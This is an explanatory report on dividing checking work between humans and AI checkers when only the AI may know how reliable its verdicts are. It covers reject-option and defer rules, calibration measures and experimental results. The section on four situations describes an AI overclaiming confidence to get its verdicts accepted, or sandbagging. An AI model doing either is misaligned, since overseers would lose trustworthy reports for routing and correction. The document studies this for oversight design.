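# Dividing checking work between humans and AI when only the AI knows how reliable it is

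## The problem, and the rule that would solve it if reliability were visible

Checking work means deciding whether each of many separate items is in order, such as whether a factual claim is true, whether a change to a program breaks something, or whether the record of an AI system's behaviour contains an action it should not have taken. An institution with thousands of such items can accept an AI system's verdict on each, pay people to check them, or mix the two. AI systems are now right more often than the people they would replace on some kinds of item, but they are less reliable on others, and a wrong verdict usually looks just like a right one. The problem is how to divide the items between people and the AI when only the AI, if anyone, has any indication of which of its verdicts to trust.

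The overseer is the person or institution that assigns the work and bears the consequences of errors (economists would say "principal"). The AI checker and the human checker give verdicts. The AI's reliability on an item, written p, is the probability that its verdict on that item is correct. Routing means deciding item by item whose verdict counts. If the overseer could see p, routing would be a matter of arithmetic. But the overseer receives only a verdict, perhaps with a confidence level reported by the AI, which may not match p.

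*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking exercise at Google DeepMind that illustrates the problem. The researchers wanted to know which of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Their AI checker searched the web for evidence on each sentence. They ran it fifty times per sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the majority verdict. The confidence was the share of the remaining answers that agreed with the majority. If it exceeded a chosen level, the approval threshold, the AI's verdict stood. Otherwise, people recruited online judged the sentence.

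Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, care about this because AI output is outgrowing people's ability to judge it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks in *Cognitive Science* how human raters can best use AI helpers and how to make human auditing cheap and effective. Its *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks what information AI systems will choose to reveal as they become more strategic. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, four AISI researchers (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) add that training an AI for human approval concentrates its errors where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything.

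### A running example

An overseer needs verdicts on 1,000 items, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. A wrong verdict costs the overseer L = 100, whether it came from the human or the AI. A human check costs c = 5 and is right with probability h = 0.85 on every item. The AI costs nothing to run and is right on 98% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. The overseer knows all these figures but cannot tell which items are hard.

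Suppose for a moment that the overseer could tell. Accepting the AI's verdict on an item costs L(1 − p) on average, which is 2 on an easy item and 40 on a hard one. Sending the item to the human costs the fee plus the human's own expected errors, c + L(1 − h), or 5 + 15 = 20. The overseer should therefore accept the AI's verdict when

L(1 − p) ≤ c + L(1 − h).

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

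p ≥ h − c/L,

which here is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. Easy items clear the threshold and hard items miss it.

The threshold is slightly below the human's accuracy, and the gap is the fee divided by the cost of an error. If a wrong verdict cost 20 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.60 and the AI could keep even the hard items. If a wrong verdict cost 10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.8495. However high the stakes, it can never pass 0.85, so the AI should still keep the easy items, where it is more reliable than the human.

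| Arrangement | Human checks | Expected wrong verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on everything | 0 | 96 | 9,600 |
| Human on everything | 1,000 | 150 | 20,000 |
| Human on 200 items picked at random | 200 | 106.8 | 11,680 |
| Human on the 200 hard items | 200 | 46 | 5,600 |

The human checker is less accurate than the AI overall (85% against 90.4%), but the best division of work between them reaches 95.4%, with fewer than half as many errors as the AI alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a combination is more accurate than either checker separately. The gain depends entirely on knowing which items to give the human. Assigning the same 200 checks at random is worse than assigning none, because a random item costs 9.6 when the AI checks it and 20 when the human does.

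An overseer who knows only the average will compare 90.4% with the threshold of 80% and leave everything to the AI. That is the correct decision on the information available, but it leaves 80 wrong verdicts among the 200 hard items. Knowing which items are hard would reduce the cost from 9,600 to 5,600. That saving of 4,000 is the most that information about reliability can be worth here, so it is not worth spending more than 4 per item on any scheme for getting that information from the AI.

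The ceiling on savings depends on how many items are hard. With 50 hard items in the thousand, it would be 1,000. Knowing which items are hard saves the most when the overseer would otherwise have little reason to prefer the AI or the human. This happens when about 47% of items are hard. Using either one alone would then cost about 20,000, and knowing which items are hard would save about 9,500.

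Somebody who knew exactly which 96 verdicts were wrong could save more than the 4,000. On true-or-false questions, they could simply reverse those verdicts. Knowing only the AI's reliability is less informative. It distinguishes hard items from easy ones, but not the 120 hard items that the AI gets right from the 80 that it gets wrong.

### Chow's reject option

A machine that recognises printed characters can either guess at a smudged letter or refuse and leave it to somebody else. C. K. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and r for a refusal, the machine should answer when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − r and refuse otherwise.

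In the running example, a "refusal" is a human check, which costs 20, while an error costs 100. So r = 20/100 = 0.2, and 1 − r is the 0.80 already derived. Chow's r combines the human's fee with the cost of the human's mistakes.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), which happens to use the same figures, shows that with a refusal cost of 0.2 it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, since the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. The overseer therefore does not need an accurate p for every item. If the AI checker honestly reported only whether each item's p was above or below 0.80, that would secure the full 4,000.

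Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, which is the share of items refused at each threshold. Items that the machine refuses at one threshold setting and answers at the next have a probability of error equal to the threshold between the two, so adding up the expected errors across all settings gives the total. An overseer with true probabilities could therefore work out how many mistakes the AI makes without learning any correct answers. If the overseer used the AI's stated confidences instead, the same calculation would give only the error rate those confidences imply. For example, if the AI stated 98% confidence on all 1,000 items, the overseer would expect 20 errors, but there would be 96.

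Honest mistakes in the probabilities also do damage. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are estimated inaccurately, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of data. An overseer might likewise set different thresholds for claims about medicine and claims about sport if the AI is overconfident in only one of those fields.

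### When human hours are rationed

So far we have assumed the overseer can buy any number of checks at 5 each. But the number of people is often fixed for the week. Suppose they can do only 100 checks, half of what the rule requires.

A human check on an item with reliability p lowers the expected cost by L(h − p) − c. The overseer should rank items by this figure and work down the list until the hours run out. When L, h and c are the same for all items, this amounts to taking the least reliable verdicts first. In the example the 100 checks go to 100 of the hard items, each saving 20, and the total comes to 7,600. One more check would cut expected error costs by 25 (from 40 to 15), so the overseer would pay up to 25 for a service whose fee is 5. The extra 20 is what scarcity adds to the price. Writing it as λ, the threshold becomes

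p ≥ h − (c + λ)/L,

or 0.60 here. The form of the rule survives and only the price in it changes.

When items differ in stakes, or when the human is better at some than at others, the least reliable verdicts are not always the ones to check. For example, an item that the AI and the human would each get right half the time should stay with the AI. If some items also take longer to read, items should be ranked by how much checking them reduces expected loss per hour of the human's time.

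In selective classification, a related line of research, the designer caps the share of items the system may refuse and looks for the lowest error rate under that cap. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) contrasts this with the approach that sets a penalty for each refusal. A cap of 20% would fit the running example exactly.

In a real queue, ordering a check now delays later checks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay in a system where a language model is backed by a pool of experts with limited capacity. The system sends an answer to the experts when its accuracy is below 1 − M/c_e, where c_e is the cost of letting a wrong answer through and M is the cost of one more referral, which includes the review itself and the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue. The paper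 assumes that the experts are always right, so the formula begins with 1 rather than h.

With the fallible human of the running example, the threshold would be h − M/L. If waiting adds 10 to the fee, M = 15 and the threshold drops to 0.70. If it adds 25, the threshold drops to 0.55, and even the hard items stay with the AI until the backlog clears. Waiting costs also climb quickly as the line grows. In the simplest version, where the experts clear at most one item at a time and nothing new arrives, the eleventh item in line adds eleven times as much waiting cost as the first.

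Rationing also changes what the overseer needs from the AI. While the threshold stays at 0.80, a yes-or-no answer about whether the AI's reliability on each item reaches 0.80 is enough. Once the threshold moves with the backlog, the overseer needs the items ranked from most to least doubtful, which yes-or-no answers cannot provide.

### Learning to defer

In Chow's setting, a refusal has a fixed cost, and what happens to the refused case afterward is not considered. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that somebody usually has to decide that case, and that this person will be better at some cases than others. They proposed "learning to defer", in which designers train a model to either answer or output PASS, based on the accuracy of the whole system, human included. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on an unpigmented form of the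 disease. The model should still answer those cases if the doctor is even worse at them, whereas Chow's rule would pass them to the doctor. Madras and colleagues proved that refusal at a fixed cost is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every item, as in the running example, where h is always 0.85.

Mozannar and Sontag gave the general rule for the version in which only errors count, which is to defer when the model's probability of being right on an item is no higher than the expert's. If asking the expert has an added cost, their condition becomes p ≤ h − c/L, where h can now vary from item to item. When the two sides are equal, either choice is equally good. They also showed why a designer may not want to train the model first and set the routing afterwards. A model of limited capacity trained to do passably on everything can end up good at nothing, but if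 one group of cases is left to the expert, the model can use its capacity on the rest.

All these rules choose one verdict and ignore the other, which can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a small constructed example in which the machine sees one feature of each case, the human sees a different one, and the right answer depends on both. Even an ideal router, which picks the correct verdict whenever at least one of the two is correct, fails on the cases that neither party can get right alone. The obvious response is to give the human the AI's evidence along with the item, but people may then copy the AI.

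How much of this carries over to an overseer with 1,000 unchecked items? The formula does. The supporting conditions mostly do not.

Mozannar and Sontag train on a sample of cases with the true answer and the expert's decision recorded for each. Jain and colleagues could see which threshold worked best because they had a trusted label for each of their 1,918 sentences. An overseer of ordinary checking work has no such labels, and producing them would take the very work that dividing the checking is meant to save.

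Saketos and colleagues drop this assumption. Their system starts without knowing how its confidence signal relates to accuracy, and it learns only from the answers it sends to the experts. If it relied on its current best estimate, a few lucky results could make a confidence level look safe. The system would then stop referring answers at that level and never get the evidence to correct the mistake. Their algorithm instead assumes each confidence level has the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, so it sends answers at untested levels to the experts until there is enough evidence to accept them. When the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from having to learn grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, which is negligible for a large operation.

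That result is encouraging, but it assumes, as the other papers do, that the relationship between the signal and the truth is fixed. In Saketos and colleagues' model, answers at a given confidence level are as accurate in the thousandth round as in the first, whatever the system has done with earlier answers. In learning to defer, the designer trains the model and reads its probabilities directly, so no intermediary has a reason to distort them. Madras and colleagues mention that the exchange between model and human could be "potentially game-theoretic" but, reasonably for their purpose, treat the human as a fixed black box and the model as a set of parameters. An overseer who asks a general-purpose AI how sure it is, and uses the reply to decide how to treat its work, cannot rely on any of these assumptions.

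### Four situations the overseer may be in

What to do instead depends on who knows how reliable the AI is. Here, an AI "knows" its reliability to the extent that something in its processing separates the verdicts that are likely to be right from the rest, and the AI can report which are which.

Perhaps neither the overseer nor the AI knows how reliable the AI is on a given item. The overseer knows only the average, 90.4%, possibly from an earlier test, and the AI cannot tell hard items from easy ones. Rewarding the AI for honesty then won't help, because it has no such information to reveal. The overseer can only study the items, for instance by having some of them checked and looking for features that the errors have in common.

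At the other end, the AI may know its reliability exactly. One truthful bit per item is then worth the full 4,000. The AI can supply that bit with no extra work, so getting the full value depends on whether it does.

A noisy signal falls between these cases. The AI's sense of its own reliability is informative, but it flags some easy items and misses some hard ones. How good the signal is in current systems is an empirical question. Two of its properties are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of correct verdicts, while discrimination is how well the confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. An AI that stated 90.4% on all 1,000 items would be perfectly calibrated but useless for routing. An AI that stated 99% on the easy items and 95% on the hard ones would be far too confident about the hard ones, but an overseer who had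 noticed the pattern could set the threshold at 97% and gain the full 4,000. Poor calibration is the lesser problem because an overseer can correct it using some labelled items, but cannot recover a distinction that the reports do not contain.

Finally, the overseer may not know what the AI's training has led it to aim for. If training has inclined it to get its verdicts accepted, it will overclaim, meaning it will report more reliability than it has, and the easiest way to do that is to state 98% on everything. An overseer who understands this will disregard the reports, fall back on the average and pay 9,600, as if the AI knew nothing about its reliability. An AI with other aims might sandbag, deliberately showing less ability than it has, so that human hours go to items that didn't need them. In both cases, unlike with the noisy signal, the reports change when the overseer changes how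 they are used. A threshold that worked on last month's reports may fail as soon as the AI's training or instructions reflect that the threshold exists.

The overseer will rarely be sure which of these situations applies, because an AI that cannot tell hard items from easy ones looks the same from outside as one that can but prefers not to say.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden effort

Economists call what one party knows and the other cannot observe private information, and they have long studied how it affects the relation between a principal and the agent who works for it. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) is the usual reference for dividing the subject into hidden knowledge, where the agent knows a fact that the principal does not, and hidden effort, or hidden action, where the agent does something that the principal cannot watch. A used-car seller who knows that the car is faulty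 has hidden knowledge. The standard case of hidden effort is an employee on a fixed wage who works slowly when nobody is looking. The textbook names are "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", though strictly adverse selection refers to knowledge that the agent has before the parties agree terms. An AI checker gets its knowledge later, item by item, as the work comes in.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the principal-agent framework fits language models that do delegated work. It names three sources of private information. The model has material in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) that the supervisor has not read. Its parameters shape its behaviour in ways that nobody can easily interpret. The supervisor may also see only part of the reasoning behind an answer, or an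 explanation made up afterwards. The position paper also claims that AI systems have goals that conflict with those of their principals, but this is the weaker half of its case because the evidence it cites comes largely from simulated settings. The claim about private information seems hard to dispute, since a supervisor who had read everything the model read and followed every step would already have done the checking.

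Checking work can involve both hidden knowledge and hidden effort, which call for different remedies. Suppose the AI gives a wrong verdict on a change to a program. If it ran the tests, found the result ambiguous and picked the likelier answer without mentioning its doubt, the problem is hidden knowledge, and the remedy is an arrangement under which the AI does better by reporting the doubt. If it skipped the tests, the problem is hidden effort, and an honest confidence report is a poor substitute for doing the work. Economists respond to hidden effort by tying pay to results, and a developer can similarly train the AI on whether its verdicts turn out to be correct. Human checkers raise the same problem, since an overseer sees their verdicts but not how carefully they checked.

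The running example leaves out hidden effort. It treats 60% accuracy on the hard items as the best the AI can do, so the only question is who should handle them. If more work on those items (running the tests, looking up the source) could raise the AI's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the AI alone would make 56 errors in the thousand items, at a cost of 5,600. The overseer would save as much as with perfect routing, without any human checks or confidence reports.

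## How much AI systems know about their own reliability

Routing can only use what the AI can tell the overseer about the reliability of its own verdicts. Researchers usually measure this by asking a model how likely it is to be right and comparing its estimates with the results. Most current models' estimates distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but less well than the overseer would want, and they are usually too high.

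### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of verdicts in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

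Discrimination has a separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict from the AI has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct verdict ranks above every wrong one. Only the order matters, so an AI that halved all its confidence levels would keep the same AUROC. Some papers, such as *CALIBER* (2026), call discrimination "failure prediction".

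An AI that states 90% confidence on each of 100 items and gets 90 of them right has a perfect ECE of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives correct and wrong verdicts the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about any model that always states its average accuracy.

Many papers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration and discrimination, which can mislead an overseer who cares about routing. The table applies all three measures to the running example of 800 easy and 200 hard items. In the third row, the AI has only a rough sense of difficulty. It doubts 70% of the hard items and 10% of the easy ones.

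| What the AI reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Most the overseer can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.4% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.087 | 0 |
| 99% on easy items, 95% on hard ones | 0.078 | 0.85 | 0.088 | 4,000 |
| 74% on the items it doubts, 95% on the rest | 0 | 0.71 | 0.079 | 1,360 |
| 98% on easy items, 60% on hard ones | 0 | 0.85 | 0.064 | 4,000 |

The AI in the second row has a slightly worse Brier score than the one in the first, but of the two, only its reports are useful for routing. The AI in the last row knows exactly how reliable it is on every item, yet its AUROC is only 0.85, because it can know that an item is hard without knowing whether its verdict on that item is wrong. The highest achievable AUROC depends on the mix of items, so values from different benchmarks are only loosely comparable.

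### Ways to get a confidence level

The simplest method is to ask. Stated confidence costs almost nothing and works with any system, including those whose developers keep the internals private.

Another method is to run the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with fifty runs per sentence. This multiplies the computation needed, and it makes the AI look reliable when it repeats the same mistake every time.

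Entropy measures how widely those answers spread. If q is the share of runs that give a particular answer, the entropy is −Σ q log q, summed over the different answers. For true-or-false verdicts, entropy and agreement rank items the same way, but they can differ when more answers are possible. Suppose ten runs split six to four on one item, while on another, six runs give the same answer and the other four each give a unique one. Agreement is the same for both items, but entropy is almost twice as high for the second. "Semantic entropy" is computed after grouping answers that mean the same thing. Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each next piece of text can also use them to compute entropy from a single run.

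A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. It uses the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) instead of the answer itself. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, built probes for models that forecast news events. In the simplest design, they averaged the activations at one layer over the whole text and fitted a weight to each number in the average, using forecasts whose outcomes they already knew. Using a probe doesn't change the model, but the overseer needs access to the model's activations and many graded answers (two of the probes used 11,835 each).

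The last option is to train a language model as a confidence estimator. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained models on roughly 10,000 questions with answers marked correct or incorrect. They then asked the estimator whether a new answer was right and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the confidence level.

Asking a model how confident it is works surprisingly well compared with more elaborate methods. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, the largest with a trillion parameters, on difficult web research and expert exam questions. Confidence stated at the end of the task had an average AUROC of 0.85, well above the scores of measures that used the models' next-word probabilities. For two of the models, they also compared stated confidence with agreement and entropy across eight runs. Stated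 confidence did best on both web research benchmarks, but a form of semantic entropy did better on the exam questions.

### Barkan, Black and Sourbut's three experiments

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether models can predict their own success. It covers models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

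In one study, models estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in one attempt. They gave these estimates before writing any code, and were warned that failure after a confident prediction would be very costly. They attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't, as measured by AUROC. More capable models were not reliably better in either respect. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

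In the next experiment, each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for working code and losing $1 for code that failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were within the models' ability. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Choosing better ones contributed very little. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

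The models made bad choices because the probabilities they stated were too high, but their choices were sensible given those probabilities. Barkan and colleagues looked for a stated probability above which each model accepted contracts, and let this threshold vary with the money the model had made so far. These thresholds predicted the great majority of decisions, and the choices were consistent with maximising expected utility with some aversion to risk.

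The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. Ten models could each take up to 70 actions per task, and the researchers asked for a new estimate after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below where it had started, because their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve and then rose gradually on tasks they would fail too. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after their first action. Models that reason at length before answering did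 no better than the others.

Most of these estimates were made before the work was finished, but an AI checker can report its confidence after reaching a verdict. This timing made a large difference in Li and colleagues' results. Halfway through a task, no signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. The AUROC of stated confidence was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, then rose to 0.85 at the end. They attribute this to models often abandoning one line of search for another, so that confidence reported halfway through concerns an approach the model will later drop. On one web research benchmark, 87% of attempts included at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per attempt. An overseer should therefore ask for the checker's confidence after it reaches a verdict.

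### Results from 2026

Some AI models still overestimate how often they will succeed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how well three models predict their own success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. The models were GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. On TBLite, a benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

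The models succeeded on about 73%, 55% and 42% of attempts at the TBLite tasks, so their predictions must have averaged roughly 86%, 77% and 80%. The weakest model was therefore almost as confident as the strongest. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were about 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40. All three would have done at least as well by stating their own average success rate whatever the task, which would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. In one case, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

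The best commercial models look better in a test that asks for their confidence along with each answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access.

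Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. It scored better than the 0.143 it would have received for stating 82.7% confidence every time, so its confidence did contain information about which answers were right. It is less clear how much this would help with checking work, where the items are more alike, because a model can score fairly well on this benchmark by being sure about arithmetic questions and unsure about questions on kiosks.

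Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, so not every model is overconfident. Newer models are not always better calibrated either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, 0.367, behind Google's previous generation. These results may not apply to models released since, such as Claude Opus 5.

### Unreported or absent?

A small Qwen model estimated that it had an 88% chance of succeeding at a task it then failed 32 times. Its processing may have contained a sign that the task was doubtful which the stated figure didn't reflect, or there may have been no such sign and 88% was the best estimate it could produce.

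Probes provide the most direct evidence that models have information they don't report. For GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and the advantage remained when they removed cases where the model mentioned a probability in its reasoning. For a smaller GLM model, the advantage was no longer statistically clear after a similar check. For a third model, trained to forecast, the probe and stated confidence discriminated equally well (0.756 and 0.758), and the probe's only advantage was better calibration. When that model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. An overseer could correct that error using graded forecasts, without looking inside the model. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, also found that probes predicted success on multi-step programming and database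 tasks better than signals from the models' output.

However, a probe trained on graded answers may simply learn what hard questions look like. A teacher can often predict which exam questions a class will get wrong without knowing what any pupil is thinking. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the activations of a different model reading the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's mistakes equally well, the information is not private to the first model.

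Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Over the full set of questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, which could hide a difference, so the researchers also looked separately at questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On those questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. That seems plausible, since models differ in which facts they have memorised but tend to find the same calculations hard.

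Xiao and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion by training language models to predict whether answers would be correct. Llama 3 70B was right 77.6% of the time when predicting whether it would answer an exam question correctly. Qwen2.5 72B, an unrelated model trained on the same records, was right about Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. They also trained a much smaller model on the graded answers of eight models, and its predictions about Llama 3 70B's answers had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence did. If this holds for checking work, an overseer with good records could learn much of what the AI knows about its reliability without asking it.

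The evidence on models' broader self-knowledge is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than other models' explanations did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concluded that deployed models don't know accurately how they differ from other models, and noted that nothing in their training selects for this knowledge. Neither result settles whether a model knows when its verdicts are wrong.

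A model's choices could also reveal information missing from its reports. If the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment had held a much better ranking of the tasks than the one they stated, and had used it, they would have departed from their own acceptance thresholds to take the right contracts. They rarely did. The experiment is less informative about whether the models privately expected lower success rates than they stated on all tasks. A risk-neutral model that acted on estimates 20 points below its stated ones would start accepting contracts at a stated 70%, and would look risk-averse.

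Training a model to report its reliability can create knowledge as well as reveal it, so better reports after training don't show that the model already knew how reliable it was. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for stating probabilities close to the eventual outcomes of its tasks. In three simulated environments, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of the gain came from tracking how far along the task was, but an improvement remained after he corrected for this. When he trained the model on live tasks in one environment, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. This looks more like learning what hard tasks have in common than like reporting uncertainty it already had.

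Hathidara compared six reward formulas in one environment, including one that rewards exaggeration, and they all produced similar AUROC. This also suggests that feedback about outcomes mattered more than a reward for honesty, though the margins of error are wide. A cleaner test would change only the reward for the model's report, without giving the model any new information about outcomes. If discrimination improved immediately, the information must already have been in the model.

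Current models seem to have a partial sense of which items are hard, though another model could supply much of the same information. They also seem to have a smaller amount of private information, which their reports sometimes leave out. An AI checker that has searched the web or run tests may have more private information, because its working contains evidence that the overseer has not read.

Incentives can only help when the AI has information about its reliability that it doesn't report. If the AI lacks this information, the overseer would have to create it by having the AI do more work on each item or by training an estimator on graded verdicts. If the AI's sense of difficulty is as rough as in the third row of the table, even complete honesty is worth only 1,360.

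## Sending uncertain items to humans: what the experiments found

Routing improves accuracy when the AI's confidence picks out items on which people do better than the AI. If the overseer sends a share s of the items to people, overall accuracy changes by

s × (human accuracy on those items − AI accuracy on those items).

In the running example, the human is 25 points more accurate than the AI on the hardest fifth of the items, so sending those to the human raises overall accuracy by 5 points. The experiments below measured accuracy and left out the human's fee, so a router succeeds in them if the human is more accurate than the AI on the items it sends.

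### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

The AI checker in the Google DeepMind exercise was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained on human-written demonstrations. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On average, 33 of the 50 runs per sentence produced a properly formatted answer. The verdict was always either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so the share of runs that agreed with the majority could not fall below 50%. The researchers used the majority opinion of three trained fact-checkers as the trusted label.

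The 475 human checkers came from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and were not selected for skill at fact-checking. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had between five and six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time (the figure in the paper's appendix is 84.7%). The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

An approval threshold of 0.62 sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the rest. Using the human majority's verdicts on the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

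The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because accuracy on these same sentences peaked around there. A threshold chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new items, but the gain does not depend on that exact number, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the AI alone.

### What to show the human

The people in that experiment worked without help from the AI. The AI was less accurate than they were on the 280 routed sentences, but its output might have helped them anyway, because an AI may find the right web page and still reach the wrong verdict.

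Jain and colleagues compared ten arrangements, with a separate group of about 72 people for each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's output: its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One of these groups saw two opposing arguments side by side, as in a debate.

Individuals working without help were right on 67.3% of the routed sentences. Those who saw the search results and quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3%. No other arrangement produced a statistically significant improvement. People who read the debate were right on 64.9%, slightly less than with no help, although that difference could be due to chance.

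How much the AI's help improved human accuracy depended on whether the AI's own verdict was right. On sentences where it was right, the quotations raised human accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences where it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without them, so the quotations did no harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right, but people also followed the AI when it was wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

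To get enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers then opened the quotations-only version to all earlier participants. The majority was right on 84.5% of the routed sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

However, the help stopped improving accuracy as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided people scored 74.1% on the routed sentences, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Routing to practised people reached 90.3% accuracy overall without help and 90.5% with the quotations.

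Some of the people who produced the 91.3% figure had already practised, so it is hard to say how much of the rise from 89.3% came from the quotations. Some of the benefit was probably real, since the ten-way comparison used separate groups at the same time. But an overseer who keeps the same human checkers for months should expect the benefit to fade and test again whether the AI's assistance still helps.

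### Nine sources, one small gain

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of work. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included questions about long texts, graduate-level science questions, factual questions that need a web search, and three sets of items about detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, stating its confidence each time. More than 420 people from Prolific supplied three to five answers per item. The researchers left one source out of the routing experiment because the AI was already right on 98.3% of it. They used 40% of the remaining items to correct the AI's confidence levels and choose thresholds, and tested routing on the other 952.

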